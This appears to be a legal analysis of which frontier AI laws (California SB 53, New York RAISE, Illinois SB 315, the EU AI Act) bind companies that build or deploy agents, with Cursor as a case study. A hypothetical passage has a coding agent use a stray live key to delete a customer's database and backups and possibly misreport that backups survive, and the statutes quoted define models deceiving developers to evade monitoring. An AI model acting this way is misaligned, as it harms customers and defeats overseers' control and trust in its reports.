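# Companies that build and run AI agents on frontier models: which laws reach them

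## Who frontier AI laws bind, and who builds on the models

Frontier AI laws place duties on the companies that train the largest AI models. California enacted the first in September 2025, New York and Illinois followed, and a chapter of the European Union's AI Act works similarly. Legislators wrote the American laws with very large harms in mind, such as a cyberattack that no person supervises or expert help with a biological weapon. Whether the laws cover a company depends on how much computation it used to train a model.

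Most companies that sell AI products have never trained a model of that size. They pay a developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google for access to one and build on top of it. Often they build an agent, which is a model given tools and permissions so that it can take many steps towards a goal with little supervision. An agent may send email, change code, move money or adjust equipment, and the company that gave it those powers usually has no duties under a frontier law. Other rules may still apply to that company, but whether a rule applies is a separate question from whether it addresses large-scale harm. A privacy statute, for example, can apply without addressing such harm.

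### From the model to the person affected

Suppose a developer trains a large model and sells access to it over the internet. A software company, the application builder, uses the model in a product that reads tenants' repair requests, finds a plumber and pays the invoice. A firm that manages rented flats in Sacramento buys the product, connects it to its email and bank account, and tells it to pay any invoice below $2,000 without asking. The firm is the agent deployer because it runs the agent, gives it access to systems and sets its tasks. The agent might close the wrong request and leave a tenant without heating, or pay a plumber twice or not at all. Neither the tenant nor the plumber has a contract with the developer, and they may not know that a model was involved.

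One company can have more than one of the four roles. A developer that sells its own agent is also a builder, and a bank that writes an agent on a rented model is both builder and deployer. Frontier laws apply to a company because it trains frontier models, whatever else it does.

### California's SB 53

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The legislature had passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Newsom vetoed it (Goodwin law firm, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025).

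*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's archive copy of the act's full text, contains the definitions that determine the act's scope. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A frontier developer is "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

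Revenue counts only once a company has passed the training test. A software firm with $5 billion in sales and a dozen agents on the market is therefore not a frontier developer of any size if it hasn't passed that test. A builder that retrains someone else's model on a huge scale is a harder case, because of how the count treats later modifications.

The act uses "deploy" in an unusual sense. A developer deploys a frontier model when it makes the model available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". So the legislature did consider builders, who combine models with other software, but the definition includes them only as third parties receiving the model. The property firm does not deploy anything in this sense when it switches on its repair agent.

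Every frontier developer has some duties, and large ones have more. A large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework, a document on how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous, the mitigations that follow, the use of outside assessors and the security of unreleased model weights (the model's numerical parameters). The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days.

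Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic report contains little beyond the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, and general restrictions on use. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how far third-party evaluators took part. Every frontier developer must also report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must also send the Office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

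Only the Attorney General can sue for the act's civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only against a large frontier developer. Smaller frontier developers have duties to publish and report, but they do not face this penalty.

Under the act's rule on internal use, a large developer that runs an agent on its own model internally must have a framework that covers the catastrophic risk of doing so, including the risk that the model circumvents oversight. But the act does not require a customer running the same model with the same tools to assess anything.

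Does harm inside a builder's product count at all? It can. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

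- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Harm that a model causes in combination with other software is exempt only where the model "did not materially contribute" to it. A developer's risk assessment therefore has to cover any foreseeable disaster in a customer's product to which the model would materially contribute.

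Whether a person meaningfully oversees an agent depends on how the deployer set it up, and whether the agent can steal anything depends on what it can reach. The developer may not know either of these things. It has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, but a deployer that sees the incident first has no duty to tell the developer. The deployer may report it through the channel that the Office must open to the public, or not report it at all.

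The legislature explained the act's narrow scope in its opening findings. Under finding (k), the law should track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". In finding (n), the legislature concedes that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". Both findings concern companies that develop models, and they explain why the act treats small developers more lightly. No finding explains why it leaves out large companies that build on someone else's model. The legislature may have considered covering those companies and decided against it, or the drafters may have been thinking only about developers.

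The act's review process is unlikely to extend it to companies that only build on models others have trained. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". All three definitions concern who trains which models.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

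Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, and two states have followed it closely. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reports in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

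The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's definitions almost word for word. Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* finds that the two laws have the same scope, except that New York's covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state and exempts accredited universities doing academic research. New York's reporting deadline is stricter, at 72 hours after the developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred. New York also requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. That office can make rules, which California's act does not provide for in the same way. But its power is to implement an article that places duties on developers, so it has a weak basis for making rules about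 builders.

New York's lawmakers took some account of downstream parties. Section 1427 leaves a large frontier developer free to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for a harm. According to Hochul's approval memorandum, quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine in *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), when an unaffiliated third party has modified a model, the developer's incident report may describe the limits of what the developer knows. Both provisions protect the developer without requiring the other party to supply the missing information.

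Section 1428(5) looks wider, but the argument that it covers agent deployers is weak. It allows the office to fine "any person" who "develops, deploys, or operates a large frontier model" in New York without a current disclosure on file, at $1,000 a day, and an agent deployer arguably operates a model. However, the fine concerns a disclosure "as required by this section", the section requires one only from large frontier developers, and the act never defines "large frontier model". Even if a court applied the clause to a deployer, the deployer would have to file information about its ownership and contact persons, which does little about catastrophic risk.

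Illinois became the third state to enact a frontier AI law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and the first to require yearly independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* again uses thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin a year later. The auditor and the developer cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment cannot depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

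An Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has met its own obligations and examines internal controls covering the developer's employees and contractors. The audit does not cover customers. The engrossed Senate version of the Illinois bill also uses New York's "any person" wording, with the same weakness, and its larger penalties ($1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations) apply only to large frontier developers.

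*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) calls the three state laws a de facto national compliance standard. That seems right for developers, who will sell the same models in all three states, but it also means that the omission the laws share now has a national effect.

The European Union's AI Act binds the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, roughly a model that can do many distinct tasks. A provider develops such a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name, according to an annotated copy of the Act's *Article 53 Obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Since 2 August 2025, all such providers have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

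Heavier duties fall on providers of models with "systemic risk". The Act's threshold is 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, though a provider can try to persuade the Commission that its model poses no such risk, according to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*. These providers must test their models adversarially and assess and mitigate risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of the models (EU AI Act, *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, 2024). The Act's definition of systemic risk, which the same page reproduces, refers to harm that can spread "at scale across the value chain". The Act therefore makes the model provider responsible for considering how harm could spread along that chain.

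Under the European rules, a provider must give information and documentation to "downstream providers", the companies that integrate its model into their own systems, with an exception for free open-source models (Hogan Lovells, *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models*, 2024). The American acts don't entitle builders to any information beyond what is in published reports.

| Law | In force | Whom it binds | Trigger | Main duties | Duty on a customer of the model? |
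|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Frontier developers; more duties for large ones | Training above 10^26 operations; "large" above $500 million revenue | Framework, transparency report, incident reports in 15 days, internal-use summaries | None |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | 1 January 2027 | The same, for models with a link to New York | The same | As California, with incident reports in 72 hours and a disclosure statement | None on the better reading; "any person" clause on disclosure filings |
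| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | Frontier developers; more duties for large ones | The same | As New York, plus a yearly independent audit | None on the better reading; similar "any person" clause in the engrossed bill |
| EU AI Act, model-level duties | 2 August 2025 | Providers of general-purpose models; more duties where there is systemic risk | Placing a model on the market; 10^25 operations for systemic risk | Documentation, copyright policy, training summary; then testing, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | None for merely building on a model; a company that modifies one substantially may become a provider |

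### What a builder adds

A builder adds capability through the software it wraps around the model, and builder and deployer between them add authority through the accounts and systems they let the agent use. Ignoring builders is therefore harder to justify than it would be if they only resold what the developer had made.

The wrapping software is called scaffolding, or a harness. It gives a model tools, a memory, planning steps and repeated attempts. Results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games, give an idea of how much the harness can matter. The games come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of them. In September 2026 the organisation behind the test ran GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship model, on the same set of games with two different harnesses and published both results on the same day.

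ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. Its best score was 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. Those scores come from different reasoning settings, but the gap was wider when both harnesses used the "high" setting, with 54.8% on Standard and 99.9% on the adapter. The better run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the best Standard run. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* highlights perhaps the most telling result, that Astra still reached 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points above its best Standard score.

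A smaller experiment in July had a similar result. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew long. When the company's researchers kept the reasoning and replaced the cuts with summaries, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in a better score, but ARC Prize's later run of Astra supports the direction of the result. Both settings are available to customers of OpenAI's programming interface. Outsiders also devise their own methods. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the previous year's competition, describes refinements that entrants built on top of commercial models, using loops that repeatedly revise an answer in response to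 feedback.

The training threshold in the frontier laws counts the operations used to train a model, so later changes in its performance don't affect whether it meets the threshold. ARC Prize tested a single model, whose legal status was the same when it scored 62.7% as when it scored 99.9%.

The jump does not measure danger, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize cautions that they do not represent the complexity of the real world. The better harness was also not the work of an application builder, since it relied on context-management features that OpenAI had designed. OpenAI in effect argued in July that such a harness adds nothing to the model and only lets it use what it learned in training. If so, a careful developer can find the ability before release by testing with good scaffolding, and its risk assessment will reflect it. This is harder when the developer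 has never seen the scaffolding, which a specialist company might write for a task such as breaking into networks. The ARC results do not show how much more a model could do with such scaffolding than in the developer's own tests.

An agent's authority depends on the access it is given, not on the model's puzzle score. In the Sacramento example, the builder could ship the same agent to two property firms. One firm lets it read the mailbox and draft replies. The other gives it credentials (the passwords and digital keys that open an account) for the bank and turns off approval for small payments. Both agents have the same model and scaffolding, but only the second can lose money overnight. A mediocre model with access to a payment system may do more financial damage than a brilliant one without it.

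In practice the two additions overlap. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let the model run its own code in a closed environment. Astra wrote route planners, combat simulators and small libraries for particular games. Permission to run code gave the model a little more authority and also made it more capable. ARC Prize saw no evidence that the model tried to break out, but that also depended partly on the access someone else had chosen to give it.

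### Three candidates for the gap

Each of the three state laws provides that its duties add to those under other law and relieve no party of them. A builder outside SB 53 is therefore still subject to any other laws that cover its business, and there are three places to look for those laws.

A use-based regime regulates AI systems according to what they are used for, regardless of how much computation went into their training. The main example is the EU's category of high-risk AI systems, which covers listed uses and safety components of regulated products. Such a regime can bind a builder or deployer that never trained a model. It is harder to apply to general-purpose agents, which have no single use until somebody gives them a task.

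Sectoral regulators already supervise banks, power companies, water utilities and similar firms. A bank supervisor can ask how a bank controls its payments, whether a clerk or an agent makes them. These regulators know their industries and have powers of inspection. But each oversees one kind of firm, and much of the law they apply predates agents, so it is uncertain how well they cover a large harm that crosses industries. The Sacramento property firm may have no comparable supervisor.

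The remaining possibility is that contract terms bind the builder. A developer sells access under a usage policy, which sets out what customers may and may not do with the model, and it can cut off a customer that breaks the policy. Frontier laws regulate this arrangement only lightly. SB 53 requires a developer to publish its general restrictions on uses of a frontier model but lets the developer decide what they are. A promise to monitor what builders do gains legal force only if a large frontier developer writes it into its published framework, because failing to comply with that framework exposes the developer to the civil penalty. The penalty would still fall on the developer, which could use only its contract against the builder and would have to be willing to enforce it against a paying customer.

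## Cursor: a coding-agent company tested against the frontier laws

Cursor is a code editor built around agents. A programmer describes a change in ordinary language, and an agent reads the project's files, edits them, runs commands and checks the result. In March 2026 more than a million people used Cursor every day, according to the venture investor Tunguz.

The agents can have a lot of authority. ITmedia's *SpaceX傘下のAIコーディングツール「Cursor」が「Grok Build」に刷新* (2026) reports that the version released in November 2026 lets one person manage tens or hundreds of them at once, and that an agent on a remote machine keeps working after the programmer has closed the laptop. The same release includes a development kit that other companies can use to build their own agents on Cursor's harness, so Cursor, itself an application builder, now has other application builders as customers.

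Customers choose which model the agent runs on. Anthropic's Claude models have done a large share of the work, but Cursor also offers models from OpenAI and Google, xAI's Grok, and its own coding model, Composer. Cursor had a commercial reason to train its own model because it competes with Anthropic and OpenAI while depending on their models, as The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) points out, and both rivals sell cheap flat-rate plans.

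In April 2026 Cursor announced a partnership with SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February. The agreement gave SpaceX the option to buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay a $10 billion fee, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Ends Cursor Partnership Over SpaceX Buyout*. SpaceX exercised the option in June and completed the purchase on 14 August. On 30 November it renamed the product Grok Build.

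### Cursor on its own

If Cursor were independent and only rented its models, it would have no duties under SB 53, and none under the New York and Illinois acts when they take effect. Cursor arguably deploys a model in SB 53's sense whenever a programmer picks Claude from the menu, but only a frontier developer has to publish the transparency report that deployment triggers. Anthropic must therefore publish the report for Claude, and it need not mention Cursor's harness.

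The other duties also don't apply to a company that rents its frontier models. A frontier AI framework covers the developer's own frontier models, and such a company has none. Illinois's yearly audit would therefore have nothing to check. Cursor also wouldn't owe summaries of risk from internal use, however heavily it relied on agents running on other companies' models.

In practice, the omission matters most for incident reporting, because Cursor runs the harness and may see an agent misbehave before the model's developer does. Illinois will give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). Cursor would have no such deadline. SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk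 also covers only frontier developers, according to AGORA's copy of the text. A builder that exaggerated the safety of its agents would instead risk liability under consumer protection law.

New York's "any person" clause on disclosure filings fits Cursor better than it fits a property firm, but the same objection applies. Levi and colleagues also list a New York test of more than $100 million in computing costs. The amended act follows California's definitions and appears to have dropped that test. If the test still applied, it would only narrow the law.

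### What SpaceX's ownership changes

SB 53 defines an affiliate as a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another, directly or through intermediaries. Cursor has plainly been an affiliate of SpaceX since 14 August. Its status before then is less clear, but an option to buy a company does not normally give control of it. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* suggests that affiliates may include major investors. That seems right only for investors with control, since the definition doesn't mention the size of a stake.

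The act's only relevant use of the word "affiliate" is in counting revenue towards the $500 million that makes a frontier developer large. Illinois has the same rule, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains. Cursor's sales now count towards SpaceX's total, but SpaceX already exceeds the threshold with the billions it earns from rockets and satellites. A subsidiary that has trained no frontier model does not become a frontier developer just because its parent has trained one.

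The affiliate rule alone gives Cursor no new duties. But if Cursor trained a frontier model itself, SpaceX's revenue would make it a large developer from the start, however little Cursor earned. It would then have to write a framework and could face the civil penalty.

A full merger would change more. According to ITmedia, SpaceX combined Cursor's product and machine-learning teams with its AI unit after the purchase. Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that Cursor co-founder Michael Truell is a senior vice president in that unit, and UA.News' *Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models* reports that Cursor helped train Grok. Combining teams does not by itself dissolve a subsidiary. But if the legal entity that trains Grok now also runs the coding agent, that entity is a frontier developer (assuming, as seems safe, that at least one Grok model took more than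 10^26 operations to train), and everything it does with Grok falls under the act.

Even then, SB 53 would cover only part of the product, because it requires a framework for "the large frontier developer's frontier models" and incident reports about "its frontier models". Suppose three programmers give the same agent the same task and the same passwords, but one runs it on Grok, one on Claude and one on Composer. SpaceX has to consider catastrophic risk in the first case. In the second, that duty belongs to Anthropic, which neither wrote the harness nor handed over the passwords. In the third, who has the duty depends on how much computation went into Composer.

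The same split applies to Cursor's internal use of agents. According to ITmedia, Cursor's engineers, product managers and designers used its own multi-agent tools to rebuild the product in a few weeks, a job they had expected to take months. SB 53's rules on internal use are meant for this kind of work, in which agents write software at the company that trains the models. SpaceX would have to assess such a project if the agents ran on Grok, but not if they ran on Claude.

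### The model Cursor trained itself

Cursor released Composer 2 in March 2026 without saying that it was built on another company's model. Within hours, users found references to Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K2.5 is open-weight, so anyone can download its parameters and run or retrain it. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Cursor then confirmed the origin. Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a statement, reproduced in Willison (2026), and described the arrangement as an authorised commercial partnership through the hosting company Fireworks AI.

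The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes what Cursor added to Kimi. Cursor's researchers first continued Kimi's pretraining on a large body of data that was mostly code, then trained the model to handle longer inputs and fine-tuned it briefly on selected coding tasks. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts programming tasks as an agent and training strengthens whatever works. Cursor says that Composer 2.5, released in May, starts from the same Kimi checkpoint.

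Cursor says its own training accounts for most of the compute behind Composer 2 and Composer 2.5. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said only about a quarter of the compute for Composer 2 came from the base model, according to eWeek. For Composer 2.5, Cursor says its further training took 85% of the compute budget, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*. Cursor had reason to stress its own contribution when it gave these figures, because it had just been criticised for leaving Kimi out of its announcement. No outsider has published a count that would confirm them.

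These shares matter in Europe because of guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025. Under their indicative test, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider of the result if the modification used more than one third of the computation that went into the original. For Composer 2, Cursor's three quarters against Moonshot's one quarter gives a ratio of 3, nine times the threshold. For Composer 2.5, the ratio is 85 to 15, or about 5.7. Cursor would exceed the threshold unless it contributed a quarter or less of the total computation, so it would still exceed it even if Robinson's figure of three quarters was greatly overstated.

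California's threshold is an absolute number, so applying it requires an estimate of Moonshot's computation as well as the same shares. A common rule of thumb multiplies six by the number of parameters and the number of training tokens (the fragments of text a model reads). Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion at a time, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, and the calculation uses the smaller figure. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency's guide and not a strong source, gives 15.5 trillion training tokens. The result is 6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion, or about 3 × 10^24 operations.

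| | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor's share of the computation (its own figures) | About 75% | 85% |
| Cursor's computation divided by Moonshot's (EU line: 0.33) | 3.0 | 5.7 |
| Moonshot's computation (estimate) | 3 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^24 |
| Cursor's computation (estimate) | 0.9 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| Total (estimate) | 1.2 × 10^25 | 2.0 × 10^25 |
| Total as a share of SB 53's 10^26 | 12% | 20% |

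The estimate for Moonshot is probably low, because the token count seems to describe the original Kimi K2, which Moonshot trained further to produce K2.5. Doubling the estimate would bring Composer 2.5 to 40% of the Californian threshold of 10^26. Composer 2.5 would reach the threshold only if Moonshot had used about five times the estimate, so Cursor very probably did not become a frontier developer by training either model.

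The Composer models are also far enough below the 10^26 threshold to avoid an ambiguity in SB 53. A builder might take an open-weight model that took 9 × 10^25 operations to train and add 2 × 10^25 of its own. The total is above 10^26, and the act's definition of a frontier model counts "the original training run" together with later modifications. But the act defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power, and this builder has used only a fifth of it. The narrower reading, under which the builder is not a frontier developer, seems better because the words about what the person has used would otherwise add nothing, though a court could disagree. The same builder would not become a provider under the European guidelines, since its addition is only 22% of the original compute.

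In Europe, then, Cursor is probably the provider of Composer, assuming that it offers the model to customers there. A regulator would probably treat Composer as a general-purpose model, because it still follows instructions in plain language, plans and uses many tools. Cursor could argue that Composer is too specialised to count as general-purpose, since the technical report says that the further pretraining specialised it on coding, but that argument looks weak given the model's range.

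As a provider, Cursor would owe the AI Act's basic model-level duties, though recital 109 limits them to the modification. Further duties may apply if a model exceeds the Act's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations. On the estimates in the table, both models exceed it once Moonshot's share is included, and Composer 2.5 exceeds it on Cursor's share alone. The margins are too small for rough estimates to be conclusive, but Cursor would at least have to calculate the training compute properly.

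None of California's duties would have required Cursor to name Kimi, even if Composer had been a frontier model. The basic transparency report does not have to say which earlier model a developer built on.

Cursor's next model may exceed California's threshold of 10^26 operations. In its Composer 2.5 announcement, Cursor said it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceX's AI unit, using ten times more total compute. If the comparison is with Composer 2.5, the new model would take about 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the threshold. The announcement also mentions a data centre, Colossus 2, with the equivalent of a million H100 chips. At a plausible 40% of their peak speed, that many chips would perform 10^26 operations in about three days.

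The announcement came in May, three months before SpaceX completed the purchase. SB 53 covers a person who has "initiated the training" of a frontier model, so Cursor may have become a frontier developer while it was still independent. The act doesn't explain how to divide a joint training run between two companies, and SpaceX could claim the run as its own because it supplied the computers. The answer matters less now that SpaceX owns Cursor, because the group's revenue makes whichever company trained the model a large frontier developer.

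Cursor also faces political pressure to replace Kimi. It told two committees of the US House of Representatives that it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models, according to UA.News. If it replaces Kimi with a model trained from scratch on this scale, the frontier laws will apply to its own model for the first time, but they still won't apply to what its agents do with Claude.

### When an agent deletes a customer's data

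A coding agent is much more likely to destroy a database than to cause a catastrophe. Suppose a firm that sells booking software to gyms asks its agent to fix a fault in a test copy of the system. In a project file, the agent finds a key that also opens the live system. It uses the key to delete the live database and the backups, and the firm loses $2 million. Anthropic supplied the model, Cursor supplied the harness, and the firm supplied the key.

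SB 53 would not require anyone to report this. AGORA's copy of the act lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

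Nobody is hurt in the example, which rules out the first and third kinds. The act counts intangible property, so the database could qualify as damaged property, but $2 million is far below the $1 billion threshold for catastrophic risk. The fourth kind has no minimum amount of harm, but it requires deception of the developer. If the agent told the gym firm that the backups were intact, it would have misled a customer, which the definition does not cover.

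If the database had belonged to an ambulance service and a patient had died, Anthropic might have had to report a loss of control. But the act doesn't define that term, and an agent that used a key its customer had left accessible may simply have made a mistake. Anthropic's 15 days would start only when it discovered the incident, and Cursor and the ambulance service would have the most useful records. If the programmer had chosen Composer 2.5 instead, probably no company would have had to report the death under SB 53, because the model is below the threshold.

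The gym firm would bear the loss at first. It could try to recover money from Cursor under their contract or general liability law, but the frontier acts would help little. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, notes that the bill contains no private right of action, so an injured customer could not sue under it.

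### OpenAI's attempt to end Cursor's access

The strongest outside pressure on Cursor in 2026 came from OpenAI, one of its model suppliers. On 28 August, two weeks after SpaceX's purchase of Cursor closed, OpenAI notified SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor and proposed a shutoff date of 12 November. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* says its custom agreement with Cursor let it cancel within a limited time after a change of control. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract provided for. Cursor would keep access to existing models until the shutoff but would get no new ones, including the forthcoming Astra.

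OpenAI's complaint was about Cursor's new owner. It did not accuse Cursor of breaking any terms, and it praised the team. It said that Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought the company, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. The admission concerned distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. OpenAI also cited safety, writing that more capable models gave it "a new level of accountability" for how customers used Astra. Thibault Sottiaux, an OpenAI executive, described the issue as a matter of trust, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*.

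Truell replied that Cursor had relied on OpenAI's platform as "neutral infrastructure". He said that OpenAI's models served about 5% of Cursor's traffic and that the two companies were talking. Musk wrote that he "couldn't care less" and called OpenAI's leaders untrustworthy. The Star's *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor* (2026) reports that within hours Anthropic said it would add computing capacity for Claude in Cursor.

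The two sides had other reasons to quarrel. Musk had sued OpenAI and lost in May, and SpaceX sells models that compete with OpenAI's. It is hard to tell from public statements how much of the decision was about safety. The planned cutoff would have been a poor safety measure. According to International Business Times, programmers could have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor with their own access keys or through cloud services such as Microsoft Azure. Cursor's harness would have run the same models with the same permissions. OpenAI would have lost its direct contract with the harness's developer and kept only its contracts with individual users and cloud services.

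The cutoff never happened. OpenAI temporarily extended Cursor's access on 12 November and announced a new agreement with SpaceX on 2 December. Cursor's customers now get the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, which OpenAI had refused to supply in August. OpenAI said that technical progress by the two teams had made the deal possible (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). The agreement also includes stronger protections on the use of OpenAI's models and their outputs, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*.

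The agreement's protection of outputs addresses the complaint about distillation. It is not clear from OpenAI's announcement whether the agreement also limits what an agent may do with a customer's passwords, or requires SpaceX to tell OpenAI when an agent causes harm. SB 53 does not require either company to include such terms.

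## The EU high-risk category applied to a general-purpose agent

Cursor probably falls under the EU AI Act's rules on models because it retrained one. The Act also has rules on AI systems, the finished tools that people use. The heaviest of these rules cover high-risk systems, and they can apply to a company that only builds or runs an agent if that agent counts as high-risk.

A general-purpose agent is hard to classify by use because the same agent might rank job applicants and order printer paper. The AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says the existing definitions of a system and a model are enough to cover them, but calls this view "only preliminary".

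### Two routes into the category

Article 6(1), the product route, applies to AI in goods that EU safety law already regulates. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) gives lifts, toys and vehicles as examples. The AI system must be the product itself or a safety component of it, and the safety law must require a third party to assess the product.

The EU narrowed the meaning of "safety component" in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). Software that only assists users, improves performance or automates something for convenience does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. An agent that decides which lift to send to which floor would normally be outside the category, while one that decides whether a lift may move with its doors open would be inside it. The Omnibus also removes machinery from the Act's direct scope. The Commission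 must instead add matching requirements to machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

Most office agents that count as high-risk will do so under Article 6(2), the listed-use route, which refers to Annex III of the Act. The annex covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and insurance, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Each area lists particular uses, so an agent that books meeting rooms for a personnel department is not high-risk merely because it works in employment.

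Article 6(3) exempts some systems on that list because they pose no significant risk. Any one of four conditions is enough, as the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas notes. The system may:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as converting CVs into one format;
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing the human assessment;
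- do preparatory work for an assessment.

A system that profiles people cannot use the exemption, as SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* points out. Profiling means automatically evaluating someone's personal characteristics, such as their performance at work. The provider decides for itself whether the exemption applies. It must document its reasons before it puts the system on the market and register the system in an EU database. The authorities can ask to see the assessment. The Omnibus shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register.

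### Intended purpose and the draft guidelines

On both routes, the classification depends on the system's intended purpose. The Act defines this as the use the provider intends, judged by its instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documentation. A use outside that purpose, even a foreseeable one, counts as misuse and does not make the system high-risk.

The definition suits a CV scanner better than a general agent, whose provider may not have had any particular use in mind. DLA Piper (2026) reports that organisations regularly ask whether tools such as Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT are automatically high-risk because a user could put them to a listed use.

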